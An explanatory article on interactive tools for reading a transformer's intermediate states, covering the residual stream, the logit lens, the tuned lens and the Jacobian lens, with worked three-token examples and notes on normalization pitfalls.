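# Interactive tools for inspecting a transformer's next-token predictions layer by layer

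## How a transformer arrives at a next-token prediction

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text as input and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Most current models are transformers, a network design introduced in 2017. A transformer converts the text into vectors (lists of numbers), changes those vectors in a series of layers, and computes the probabilities from the last layer's output. Chatbot users see only the final result, but researchers have built interactive tools that translate the vectors between layers into words, so that users can see how a prediction changes from layer to layer.

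The prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" is a convenient example to follow through a transformer. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses it to demonstrate a browser tool of the same name on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The model completes the prompt with "Rome".

### From text to vectors

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or parts of words, so a tokenizer first cuts the text into them. English words mostly take about one token each. Other languages often need more. In an example in *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a German title of 12 words becomes 27 tokens. Tokenizers also differ between models. The one in Llama-3.1 splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, the last of which is "um", so if the six other words take one token each, the prompt is ten tokens long.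 A tool that displays this prompt needs four places for "Colosseum", and the "next token" at any place may be a fragment of a word.

The model then looks up each token in an embedding table, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. For Llama-3.1-70B, a row holds 8,192 numbers. At this point the vector for "of" is the same in every text. The model also needs information about the order of the tokens. The simplest method adds a second vector for the position, but Llama 3.1 uses rotary embeddings, which encode position during the attention step.

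*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the family, gives the dimensions of three sizes, all with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens:

| | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 80 | 126 |
| Numbers in each state | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| Inner width of the feed-forward block | 14,336 | 28,672 | 53,248 |
| Attention heads per layer | 32 | 64 | 128 |

### What a layer adds

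After each layer, the model holds a vector, called a state, for each token position. The states at one position, from the embedding to the last layer, make up that position's residual stream. The stream is called "residual" because each layer adds updates to the state instead of replacing it. Each layer adds two updates, one from an attention block and one from a feed-forward block.

Attention brings in information from other positions. For each position the block multiplies the state by three trained matrices and gets a query, a key and a content vector (textbooks call this last one the "value"). It then compares the query at position *i* with the key at position *j*, turns the resulting scores into weights, and uses the weights to mix the content vectors:

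$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, c_j$$

$d_k$ is the length of a key, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. The middle formula is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. A layer runs many of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The 70B model has 64 heads per layer. Another matrix combines the heads' results into a single update.

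The sums stop at *j* = *i* because of the causal mask, which prevents each position from drawing on later ones. The software sets the score for every later position to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. Training requires the mask because predicting the next token would be trivial if that token were available. The mask also means that the states of two prompts can differ only from the first differing token onwards. If a user swaps "Colosseum" for "Eiffel Tower" in the example, both versions begin with "The", so their states at that position are identical in every layer.

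As Jurafsky and Martin note in their 2025 draft of the same textbook, attention is the only component that takes input from other tokens. In the example, the model predicts "Rome" from the residual stream at "of", a word that has nothing to do with Rome. Any information about the Colosseum at that position must therefore have come from earlier positions through attention, in one or more layers.

The feed-forward block works on each position separately. In its basic form, it multiplies the state by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. In the 70B model, the state goes from 8,192 numbers to 28,672 and back. The weights are the same at every position but differ from layer to layer. Both kinds of block first rescale a copy of their input to a standard size, leaving the stream itself unscaled.

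Written for one position, with *a* for the attention update and *f* for the feed-forward update, layer ℓ comes down to the equation that Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, put at the start of their survey:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + f_\ell$$

In most models the feed-forward block takes the state with the attention update already in it. GPT-J, an older open model, runs the two blocks in parallel on the same input and then sums their outputs, as *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) notes. The equation holds either way. Applied through all *L* layers, it gives

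$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + f_\ell)$$

For Llama-3.1-70B the last state is thus the embedding of one token plus 160 updates.

### From the last state to a token

The layers don't rescale the residual stream, so the model must rescale the last state before using it, a step called the final normalization. Standard layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a trained gain and offset to each entry. The Llama models use a simpler version, RMSNorm, which skips subtracting the mean and divides by the root mean square of the entries.

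The unembedding matrix, written $W_U$, then turns the normalized state into one score per vocabulary token. It holds one vector for each token, and a token's score is the dot product of that vector with the state. At 128,000 tokens and 8,192 numbers apiece, the matrix has about a billion entries. (Many models save this space by using the embedding table a second time, in reverse.) The raw scores are the logits, and a softmax over them yields the probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the whole step in one line:

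$$p = \operatorname{softmax}(W_U \, \mathrm{LN}(h_L))$$

where LN stands for the final normalization. Only differences between logits count. Adding ten to every logit changes no probability at all, while a lead of one logit makes a token about 2.7 times as probable as its rival.

The software then uses the probabilities to choose a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, often after discarding the unlikely ones. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen share. The software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "So long and thanks for". With "all" appended, it assigns "the" a probability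 of 0.77.

The model runs once for each token it generates, so a 200-token reply takes 200 runs. The causal mask prevents a new token from changing the states of earlier tokens, so the software can keep their keys and content vectors in memory and compute only what the new token requires.

### A prediction at every position

The model applies the same final normalization and matrix at each of the ten positions in the Colosseum prompt, not just the last, and produces a complete probability distribution over the vocabulary each time. At "um" it predicts what follows "The Colosseum", and at "is" it predicts what follows "The Colosseum is". Newcomers often find it odd that the predictions inside the prompt exist, and a chat program doesn't use them because the next token is already there.

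A transformer predicts the next token at every position in its input because it is trained to do so. During training, the model processes a long passage in one run and, at each position, assigns a probability *p* to the token that really came next. The penalty at that position is −log *p*, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty over the passage. Llama 3 was trained on passages of 8,192 tokens, so each passage supplied thousands of predictions to learn from. The causal mask prevents each position from using later tokens, so the model cannot see the token it has to predict.

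A position and a layer therefore identify each state. Northeastern University's *Week 1*, an introductory unit of a course on interpretability, presents the transformer as a grid of these states. For the seven-word Colosseum prompt on the 70B model, the grid has 10 × 80 = 800 states after the embedding. They contain about 6.5 million numbers, which no one can read directly.

### Why a state before the last layer may be readable

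The final normalization and $W_U$ can be applied to the state after any layer, because every state has the same width. The state after layer 40 is the embedding plus the first 80 of the 160 updates, so it is a partial sum of the series that produces the final state. If the updates that favour "Rome" arrive gradually, the partial sums should start to lean towards "Rome" before the last layer. For a given rescaling factor in the final normalization, the logit for "Rome" is the sum of one contribution from the embedding and one from each update.

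Rai and colleagues use the term "iterative inference perspective" for the idea that each layer refines a provisional prediction of the next token. Early evidence for it came from the logit lens, which applies the model's last steps to earlier states. The blog post that introduced the logit lens, nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020), found that the resulting distributions gradually approached the final one and often came close to it well before the last layer. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes such intermediate readings as "proto-predictions" that later layers typically sharpen rather than replace.

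Adding each layer's update to the residual stream does not guarantee that earlier information survives, because a later update can point the opposite way and cancel an earlier one. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* therefore overstates the case when it says that this structure "ensures that information is preserved and incrementally refined across depth". Training penalizes only the prediction from the last state, so it does not directly push the intermediate states toward a form that $W_U$ can decode. Jurafsky and Martin note that the stream mostly represents the current token in the early layers and only later the following one. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) cites a finding that the residual stream rotates almost like a rigid body from one depth to the next, with the prediction reaching the output directions only in the last few layers. If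 that holds widely, a middle state might contain the answer in a form that $W_U$ does not pick up.

Researchers also disagree about what the layers do at each stage. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reviews several accounts. A 2024 study found four phases: the model first assembles tokens into larger units, then builds features, then gathers candidates for the next token, and finally suppresses the irrelevant ones. On this account, a reading in vocabulary terms makes sense mainly in the later half. A 2025 study instead described the early layers as statistical guessers that already push towards common tokens, with context coming in afterwards. The additive structure makes an early reading possible and worth trying, but its quality has to be checked for each model and each layer.

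### What an inspector needs

None of this is visible in a chat window, which shows only the finished reply. Reading the states requires access to the weights and software that records the states as the model runs. Jurafsky and Martin call a model open-weight if its makers publish the weights for anyone to run, and closed or proprietary if outsiders can reach it only through an app or a programming interface. Public inspection tools therefore work on open-weight models such as Llama. Developers of closed models can build the same kind of tool for themselves. According to the online tutorial *The Jacobian lens*, Anthropic applied the Jacobian lens, a newer way to read states, to its own Claude models. Even a model with published weights can be impractical to run, since 70 billion parameters at two bytes each fill 140 gigabytes of memory. PatchLens therefore relies on a remote service that runs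 the model for its users.

Most open-weight families include a base model, trained only to continue text, and a chat model, trained further on instructions and preferred answers. In normal use, a chat model also receives hidden text around the user's words, such as a system prompt, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as silently prepended. A bare prompt typed into an inspection tool may therefore get a different continuation from the one a chatbot would give.

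A user inspecting the Colosseum prompt with one of these tools will usually first want to know what the model predicts at a given position, which may not be "Rome" and may be only part of a word. If it is "Rome", the user will next want to know at which layer the prediction appears and whether it stays, and then which attention heads or feed-forward blocks produced it, since more than one probably contributed. The hardest question is whether the model uses what the tool displays. A state can contain "Rome" in readable form without any later layer drawing on it, so Lincroft and colleagues distinguish what a model represents from what it uses.

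## Projecting an intermediate state onto the vocabulary

The simplest way to find out whether the state at "of" already leans towards "Rome" after layer 40 is to treat it as if it were the last state. The logit lens does this by skipping the remaining layers and sending the state straight through the final normalization and the unembedding matrix. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) gives the formula:

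$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \operatorname{softmax}(W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell))$$

A tool carries it out in five steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the state *h* at the chosen layer and position.
2. Apply the model's final normalization to *h*, including the trained gain and, if there is one, the offset.
3. Multiply the result by $W_U$, which gives one logit per vocabulary token.
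4. Apply the softmax to turn the logits into probabilities.
5. Sort the tokens by probability and keep the top few.

One run produces the states for every layer and position, and no step involves training. Lincroft and colleagues chose the logit lens for PatchLens partly because it works on any model their remote service offers, whereas newer lenses must be fitted to each model.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) note in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens amounts to setting all later updates to zero. At layer 40 of Llama-3.1-70B, the readout is what the model would output if the second half of its layers added nothing, which never happens in normal use. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), the lens works directly only in models that normalize each block's input, as Llama does, not in those that normalize the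 residual stream itself.

The top tokens are not always guesses about the next word. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", Lincroft and colleagues show that the layer-20 state at "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third, though neither is a likely continuation of "The Eiffel Tower". In the Colosseum prompt, the ten highest-ranked tokens at "um" after layer 40 include "Rome" but not the model's final prediction for the next token. These states probably hold facts about the landmark that later positions can retrieve through attention, and $W_U$ happens to make some of those facts readable.

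### The 2020 post

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist applied the lens to a GPT-2 model with 48 layers, states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The main test text was part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. nostalgebraist plotted the top-ranked token at each position for every second layer.

The early layers gave either nonsense or shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and the later layers gave better guesses. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" before it settled on the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it showed "million" and later a comma instead of the correct "billion", because the model's own prediction was wrong.

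GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so the lens turns the embedding back into roughly the input token. Surprisingly, after the first layer the readout was already closer to the final output than to the input, and nostalgebraist concluded that the model discards its input almost at once. Measured from the input instead of the output, as commenters suggested, the jump after the first layer was still there but far smaller. Many input tokens also kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands, which is high in a vocabulary of 50,000. The claim that the model discards its input was therefore too strong, and it had depended partly on the choice of measure.

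A second test used a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens showed the word only in the last few layers. The model must have carried the information from the first occurrence in some form that the lens did not pick up in most layers.

nostalgebraist's explanation for why the method works at all had two parts. Since each layer adds to the state, a direction tends to keep its meaning from one layer to the next. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. Neither part is a guarantee. As the post points out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and compute exactly the same outputs, and the lens would then show nonsense. The explanation also predicts a gradual shift from input-like to output-like states, which is not what the plots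 showed. One commenter thought the early jump natural, because the embedding reflects a single word and the first layer brings in the whole context.

Another commenter pointed out that a paper on BERT, an older language model, had described essentially the same technique a few months earlier.

### An example with three tokens

To see what each step contributes, suppose a model's state has two numbers and its vocabulary has three tokens, whose rows in $W_U$ are Paris (2, 0), Rome (0, 2) and city (1, 1). The final normalization divides the state by the root mean square of its entries and, for now, has no gain.

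After some layer, the state is (1, 3). Its root mean square is √((1 + 9)/2) ≈ 2.24, so the normalized state is (0.45, 1.34). The dot products with the three rows are 0.89 for Paris, 2.68 for Rome and 1.79 for city. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.11, 0.63 and 0.26, so the lens shows "Rome".

The next layer adds the update (5, 0), which makes the state (6, 3). The root mean square is now 4.74, and the normalized state is (1.26, 0.63). The logits are 2.53, 1.26 and 1.90, and the probabilities are 0.55, 0.16 and 0.29. The top token has changed to "Paris".

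If a programmer forgets the normalization, the logits for (6, 3) are 12, 6 and 9, and Paris gets a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.55. The order of the tokens is still right, because dividing a vector by a positive number doesn't reorder its dot products. But with normalization, no state in this model can give Paris more than 0.87, so the model could never output 0.95.

Real models also have a trained gain, which multiplies each entry separately. *Centered Ablation* (2026) writes the normalization as

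$$N(h) = \frac{G\,h}{\operatorname{rms}(h)}$$

where *G* holds the gains. With gains of 0.4 and 1.5, the normalized state (1.26, 0.63) becomes (0.51, 0.95), and the logits are 1.01, 1.90 and 1.46. Rome is back on top:

| State and method | Paris | Rome | city |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3), normalized | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| (6, 3), normalized | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| (6, 3), normalization skipped | 0.95 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
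| (6, 3), normalized with gain (0.4, 1.5) | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.31 |

The gain can change which token ranks first because it effectively changes the token vectors. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that one can multiply the gain into the rows of $W_U$ without altering any logit. Here the rows become Paris (0.8, 0), Rome (0, 3) and city (0.4, 1.5), so Rome has by far the longest vector. In a model with this gain, Rome also ranks first at (1, 3), with probability 0.84. A tool that left out the gain would wrongly show a switch from Rome to Paris.

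A lens must therefore apply the final normalization exactly as the model does. Besides rescaling the state and applying a gain, full layer normalization subtracts the mean and adds a trained offset, which comes after the gain in the pseudocode of *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022). The offset changes each token's logit by a fixed amount, whatever the state.

Some published formulas for the logit lens leave out normalization. *LLM Microscope* (2025) defines the lens as $W_U h$. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also prints the projection without normalization, and explains in a footnote that its layer equations omit it for simplicity. Either team's code may well include the step, but a reader who copies the formula will not have it. Even the 2020 plots applied only part of the step, using states taken after layer normalization "but before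 the learned point-wise transformation", that is, before the gain and offset.

The division matters most when a user compares layers. If the state (6, 3) doubled in length to (12, 6), the correct readout would stay the same, but the version without normalization would raise the probability of Paris from 0.95 to 0.998. A rise in probability across layers could then reflect only longer vectors. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) identifies keeping the output's scale fixed as a distinct function of the final normalization. Very short vectors cause a different problem. *Backward Lens* (2024), which projects gradients (the signals used to adjust weights in training), found that vectors close to zero all give tokens resembling the readout of the zero vector, and that normalizing them first helped.

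### Where in the layer to read

A tool can read the residual stream at two points in each layer, after the attention block adds its update and after the feed-forward block adds its own. Most displays use only the second. Reading both in Llama-3.1-70B gives 161 readouts per position instead of 81, counting the embedding. The extra readouts are useful when the top token changes within a layer, because they show which block's update changed it. GPT-J has no state between the two blocks because it runs them in parallel.

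*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, projects the intermediate state onto the vocabulary at two points in each layer to find where a model suppresses the correct answer. It takes readings before the attention block and before the feed-forward block, plus one after the last layer. "Before layer 41" and "after layer 40" are the same state, and some programs count layers from zero, so two tools can label the same readout with different numbers.

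A programmer who records "the input of the block" may get the rescaled copy that the block works on, which is the wrong vector. It already includes the block's own gain, which generally differs from the final normalization's gain. Applying the final normalization twice is also a mistake. In the three-token model with the gain, doing so raises Rome at (6, 3) from 0.49 to 0.81. The character-counting study therefore checks whether a vector has already been through a normalization layer before applying one.

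A tool can also project one block's update by itself, but the result describes only what that block contributed, not the full state of the residual stream.

### Which number to show

A display usually has room for the top token and one number, so someone has to choose the number. The two states from the example, with (6, 3) as the last state and no gain, give these values:

| Measure | At (1, 3) | At (6, 3) | What it leaves out |
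|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of Paris | 0.11 | 0.55 | Which rivals share the rest |
| Rank of Paris | 3 | 1 | The size of the lead |
| Logit of Paris minus logit of Rome | −1.79 | 1.26 | Every other token |
| Entropy | 0.88 | 0.98 | Which token leads |
| Divergence from the last layer | 0.73 | 0 | Which tokens account for the gap |

Probability is the easiest measure to understand, and it suits checking whether an answer has become dominant. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used it to estimate when nine models had settled on an answer while still writing out their reasoning. They counted a model as committed once the correct answer's token exceeded a probability of 0.3, then checked that their results held for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. Probability is less useful for a token that is still very unlikely. A rise from one in a million to one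 in ten thousand is a large change in the logits but invisible on a colour scale from 0 to 1.

nostalgebraist plotted the rank of the model's final choice at each layer to show how it moves toward the top. A token ranked third in the middle layers is much closer to becoming the top prediction than one ranked 30,000th, but a display of each layer's top token omits both. Some studies check only whether the top token matches the final one. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) does this for protein models, whose vocabulary is little more than the amino-acid alphabet. With a large vocabulary, this check doesn't distinguish near misses from tokens ranked far lower.

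The logit difference compares two chosen answers. Rai and colleagues recommend it for patching experiments because it cancels anything that raises both answers equally, and they say that probability can miss parts of a model that push the correct answer down. However, Paris can be well ahead of Rome while both are thousands of places from the top. A single raw logit is worse, since only differences between logits affect the output. The colours in the first plots of the 2020 post showed the top token's logit, which does not show how close the runner-up was.

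Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread across tokens. It is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when every token has the same share. The states (1, 3) and (3, 1) have the same entropy, though one gives Rome the higher probability and the other Paris. An early layer can therefore have low entropy even when the lens assigns most of the probability to a token other than the model's final prediction.

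The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares a layer's whole distribution with the final one:

$$D(p_L \,\|\, p_\ell) = \sum_v p_L(v) \log \frac{p_L(v)}{p_\ell(v)}$$

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Swapping them changes the result, from 0.73 to 0.69 in the example, so the divergence isn't a distance, and a tool should state which order it uses. The divergence treats the last layer as the reference, so it measures how close a readout is to the model's output, not whether either is correct.

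Any measure that tracks a chosen answer across layers requires that answer to be a single token. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) studied how three models judge whether a news article is real or fake, so they turned the task into a choice between A and B. They measured confidence both as the probability of the top token in the full vocabulary and as the probability of A or B after rescaling the two to sum to 1. The second measure can make a model seem much more confident. In the three-token example, leaving out "city" and rescaling raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.55 to 0.78.

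In the middle layers, the top token in the full vocabulary was often an ordinary word rather than an answer letter. Accuracy measured by the top token stayed near zero until about layer 22 of 32. A readout restricted to A and B would have returned one of them at every layer, even where neither was likely. Singh and colleagues also found that, on unaltered articles, confidence rose above accuracy in the upper layers, then fell in the last few. A high probability a few layers before the end may therefore overstate the model's final confidence.

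### Checking the last layer

The logit lens can be checked at the last layer. There are no later updates to drop there, so the lens performs the same computation that produces the model's output, and its logits must equal the model's own, apart from small rounding differences. Singh and colleagues note that their last readout meets this condition, and in PatchLens the last cell of the last row is the model's next-token prediction.

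The test should compare all the logits, not just the top token, at several positions and on several prompts. In the example without a gain, a tool that skips the normalization still ranks Paris first, so it would pass a test of the top token alone, even though it shows 0.95 instead of the model's 0.55. Comparing all the logits detects that error, as well as a missing gain, a normalization applied twice, or the wrong matrix.

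The test does not check the earlier layers. The model in the example could reach (6, 3) from (1, 3) with the update (5, 0), or from (3, 1) with the update (3, 2). Before the last layer, the lens would show Rome at 0.63 in one case and Paris at 0.63 in the other, but the comparison at the last layer would be the same. Two different lenses can also both pass the test. The Jacobian lens multiplies the state by a matrix that has no effect at the last layer, so it agrees with the logit lens there. *MicroLens* (2026) edited the states of a Gemma model along the directions that each lens assigns to a token. The directions coincided in the top layers, but in lower layers the edits had very different effects.

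*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) warns that intermediate states may represent information along different directions than the final state does. This weakness led to the fitted lenses. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, responded to the problem by using the logit lens only on the last ten layers, where the readouts were visibly meaningful. It treated them as signs of what can be decoded from a state, not as direct evidence of what causes the output.

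## Choosing between the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

The logit lens misses "Rome" at layer 40 if the model stores it there along a different direction from the one $W_U$ assigns to it. Two newer lenses therefore translate the state before projecting it. The tuned lens (2023) learns its translation by training, and the Jacobian lens (2026) computes one from the model's derivatives. These two lenses measure different things, so they can give different results for the same state even when both work as intended.

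### Where the logit lens goes wrong

Belrose and colleagues measured the mismatch between layers in a 12-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family. For each layer they computed the covariance matrix of the states, which records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. The further apart two layers were, the less their matrices resembled each other, and the last layer's matrix often differed sharply from earlier ones. The researchers could see the gradual drift only after they removed two entries with enormous variance, which first appeared at layer 4.

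The team also tested whether the logit lens favours some tokens regardless of the text. They averaged the lens's probabilities over many positions, did the same for the model's final probabilities, and computed the divergence between the two averages. In GPT-Neo-2.7B it was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, which means roughly that the lens's probabilities for the tokens the model typically outputs were 16 to 32 times too low. By comparison, the divergence between the averaged final outputs of a small Pythia model and one 75 times its size is 0.0068 bits. A token's probability may therefore rise steadily through the layers only because the lens's bias fades towards the end.

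On two other open models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. A user who sees "city" displayed at the input "city" could mistake it for a prediction that the word will repeat. In 2021, nostalgebraist tried running each state through the model's last layer before projecting it, but this only partly fixed the problem on GPT-Neo.

### The tuned lens

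The tuned lens inserts an affine map, meaning a matrix and an offset, before the usual two steps:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \operatorname{softmax}(W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

The tuned lens has a separate matrix $A_\ell$ and offset $b_\ell$ for each layer. The matrix converts the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer. The offset is needed because the updates from later layers do not average out to zero, so dropping them, as the logit lens does, removes something the model relies on.

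Training leaves the model untouched and adjusts only the maps, to minimize the average divergence of the lens's distribution from the model's final one:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ D(p_L \,\|\, p_\ell) \right]$$

Belrose and colleagues initialized each map to the identity, so it began as a logit lens, and trained it for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, a total of about 66 million tokens. They found that learning a separate unembedding matrix for each layer took considerably more training and often gave worse results.

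The maps greatly reduced the bias and lowered the perplexity, a measure of how badly a distribution predicts the actual next token, at every layer of every Pythia model tested. In a GPT-Neo example, the logit lens showed nothing interpretable before layer 21, while the tuned lens gave plausible words much earlier. Maps trained for one layer mostly worked on neighbouring layers too, but they lost more accuracy when the two layers' covariance matrices were less alike. This fits the idea that the maps correct a drift in coordinates between layers.

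### What a trained map can add

Training a map to match the final output does not limit it to translating what a state contains. If states that contain "spider" usually lead to the answer "eight", the map can lower its loss by turning "spider" into "eight", even if the model computes the number only in later layers. The readout would then show "eight" before the state contains it.

Belrose and colleagues argue that their loss prevents the maps from learning extra information, because the target is the model's own distribution and not the correct answer. This stops a map from learning facts the model lacks, but the map can still anticipate what the model computes later. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, the inventors of the Jacobian lens found that this happens in practice, with the tuned lens tending to skip to the final answer on prompts that need an unspoken intermediate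 step.

The tuned lens can also mislead users at early layers. If a state held no information about the next token, the best map the lens could learn would ignore the state and return the model's average output, with common words such as "the" ranked highest. Users could mistake these plausible words for a real prediction, whereas a failing logit lens often shows nonsense, which is easier to recognize as a failure.

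The tuned lens estimates the model's final prediction from an early state much better than the logit lens does, but its readout is not a list of what that state contains.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens is calculated, without training, from how small changes in a state affect the model's final states.

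Suppose someone adds a tiny vector δ to the state at position *t* after layer ℓ. The change passes through the remaining layers and, through attention, also reaches later positions. The final state at position *t′* then shifts by approximately

$$\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \, \delta$$

The fraction is a Jacobian, a square matrix of derivatives. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the change in the *i*-th number of the final state per unit change in the *j*-th number of the earlier state. The Jacobian is zero for positions before *t* because of the causal mask.

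The Jacobian differs from one text and position to the next. The J-lens uses the average over texts *x*, positions *t*, and all positions *t′* from *t* onwards:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; t,\; t' \ge t}\left[ \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \right], \qquad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \operatorname{softmax}(W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobian over 1,000 prompts. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. This is a natural special case because the last state in the residual stream is the earlier state plus the later updates. At *t′* = *t*, the Jacobian is therefore the identity plus the derivative of those updates, and the logit lens omits that derivative.

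The three-token model from the previous section shows how the lenses differ. Its tokens are Paris (2, 0), Rome (0, 2) and city (1, 1), and the state is (1, 3). The table gives the top token for two versions of the remaining layers, one that adds the same vector to every state and one that swaps its two numbers:

| Remaining layers | Logit lens | Tuned lens | J-lens | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
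| Add (5, 0) to every state | Rome, 0.63 | Paris, 0.55 | Rome, 0.63 | Paris, 0.55 |
| Swap the two numbers | Rome, 0.63 | Paris, 0.63 | Paris, 0.63 | Paris, 0.63 |

The swap only changes the coordinates, and both newer lenses correct for it. The added vector does not depend on the text, so a perfectly trained tuned lens includes it in the offset and predicts the output correctly. The J-lens has no offset, and adding a constant does not change any derivative, so it still shows Rome, the token this state favours.

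### Why the Jacobian is averaged

A Jacobian computed from a single prompt mixes a concept's general effect on the output with effects specific to that prompt. In a quiz about capitals, for example, strengthening "France" in a hidden state may mainly make the model more likely to output "Paris". Averaging Jacobians over unrelated texts largely cancels these specific effects and leaves the tendency to output "France". *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, describes this as keeping the directions that generally make a concept available for later wording. Averaging also produces one fixed matrix per layer, which an interactive tool can apply to any prompt.

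The Jacobian lens (J-lens) includes effects on later positions, which changes what its readout means. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026) illustrates this with "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves facts about Jordan at the word "Jordan", where "basketball" is an unlikely next token but a likely one soon after. A lens based only on the next token is therefore unlikely to rank "basketball" highly there. The J-lens does, because increasing "basketball" at "Jordan" makes the model more likely to say it later. The same applies to "Rome" at the end of "Colosseum".

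Nanda reports that, in tests from the paper's appendix, variants restricted to a single position did only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the measured advantage came from including later tokens. Gurnee and colleagues added that even these variants looked better in earlier layers, an improvement their tests may not have captured.

*J-Space* compares the logit lens and the J-lens on Google's 34-layer Gemma-3-4B, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, the logit lens gave possible continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, followed by "eight" at layer 29. The J-lens showed "Spiders" at layer 21, ranked it first from layer 22 to 24, and then showed body parts such as "legs" and "claws". In this one example, the J-lens revealed an intermediate step earlier than the logit lens did, but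 that step, "Spiders", is a poor continuation of the prompt.

### Fitting the matrix

Software computes the Jacobian with backward passes, which are also used to compute gradients in training. Each pass sums one component of the final state over all positions and computes the derivatives of that sum with respect to the states at every layer and position. A complete Jacobian therefore takes one pass per component for each prompt. For Llama-3.1-70B, that is 8,192 passes per prompt, or about 8.2 million for 1,000 prompts.

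Far fewer than 1,000 prompts appear to be enough. Nanda cites a test in the paper's appendix in which 10 prompts worked almost as well, and even one did respectably. It probably helps that a 128-token prompt contains 8,256 pairs of positions, counting each position paired with itself and with every later one. His team also tried a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, and four prompts took about an hour on eight high-end H200 processors. Some models need no fitting because the *jacobian lens* collection on Hugging Face has ready-made lenses for them.

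Two implementations can both follow the formula and still differ in ways that matter to someone loading a finished lens:

- *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* notes that the paper writes an average over later positions, while the published code sums over them. If every pair of positions has equal weight, the two matrices differ only by a constant factor, which the final normalization removes. Averaging separately for each starting position would give more weight to pairs near the end of the text.
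- The first few positions of a text have atypical states because they attract a great deal of attention, so most recipes leave them out. The published code skips 16 positions, and Nanda's team skipped 4.
- Some lenses target the next-to-last layer instead of the last. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, another collection of fitted lenses, does so for all eight of its models. Such a lens equals the logit lens at the next-to-last layer, and a tool needs the plain logit lens to display the model's actual output in the last row.

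The final normalization can also cause errors. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes out the logit of a token *w*. With $u_w$ for the token's row in $W_U$ and *G* for the trained gain, it is

$$\frac{(J_\ell^\top G \, u_w) \cdot h_\ell}{\operatorname{rms}(J_\ell h_\ell)}$$

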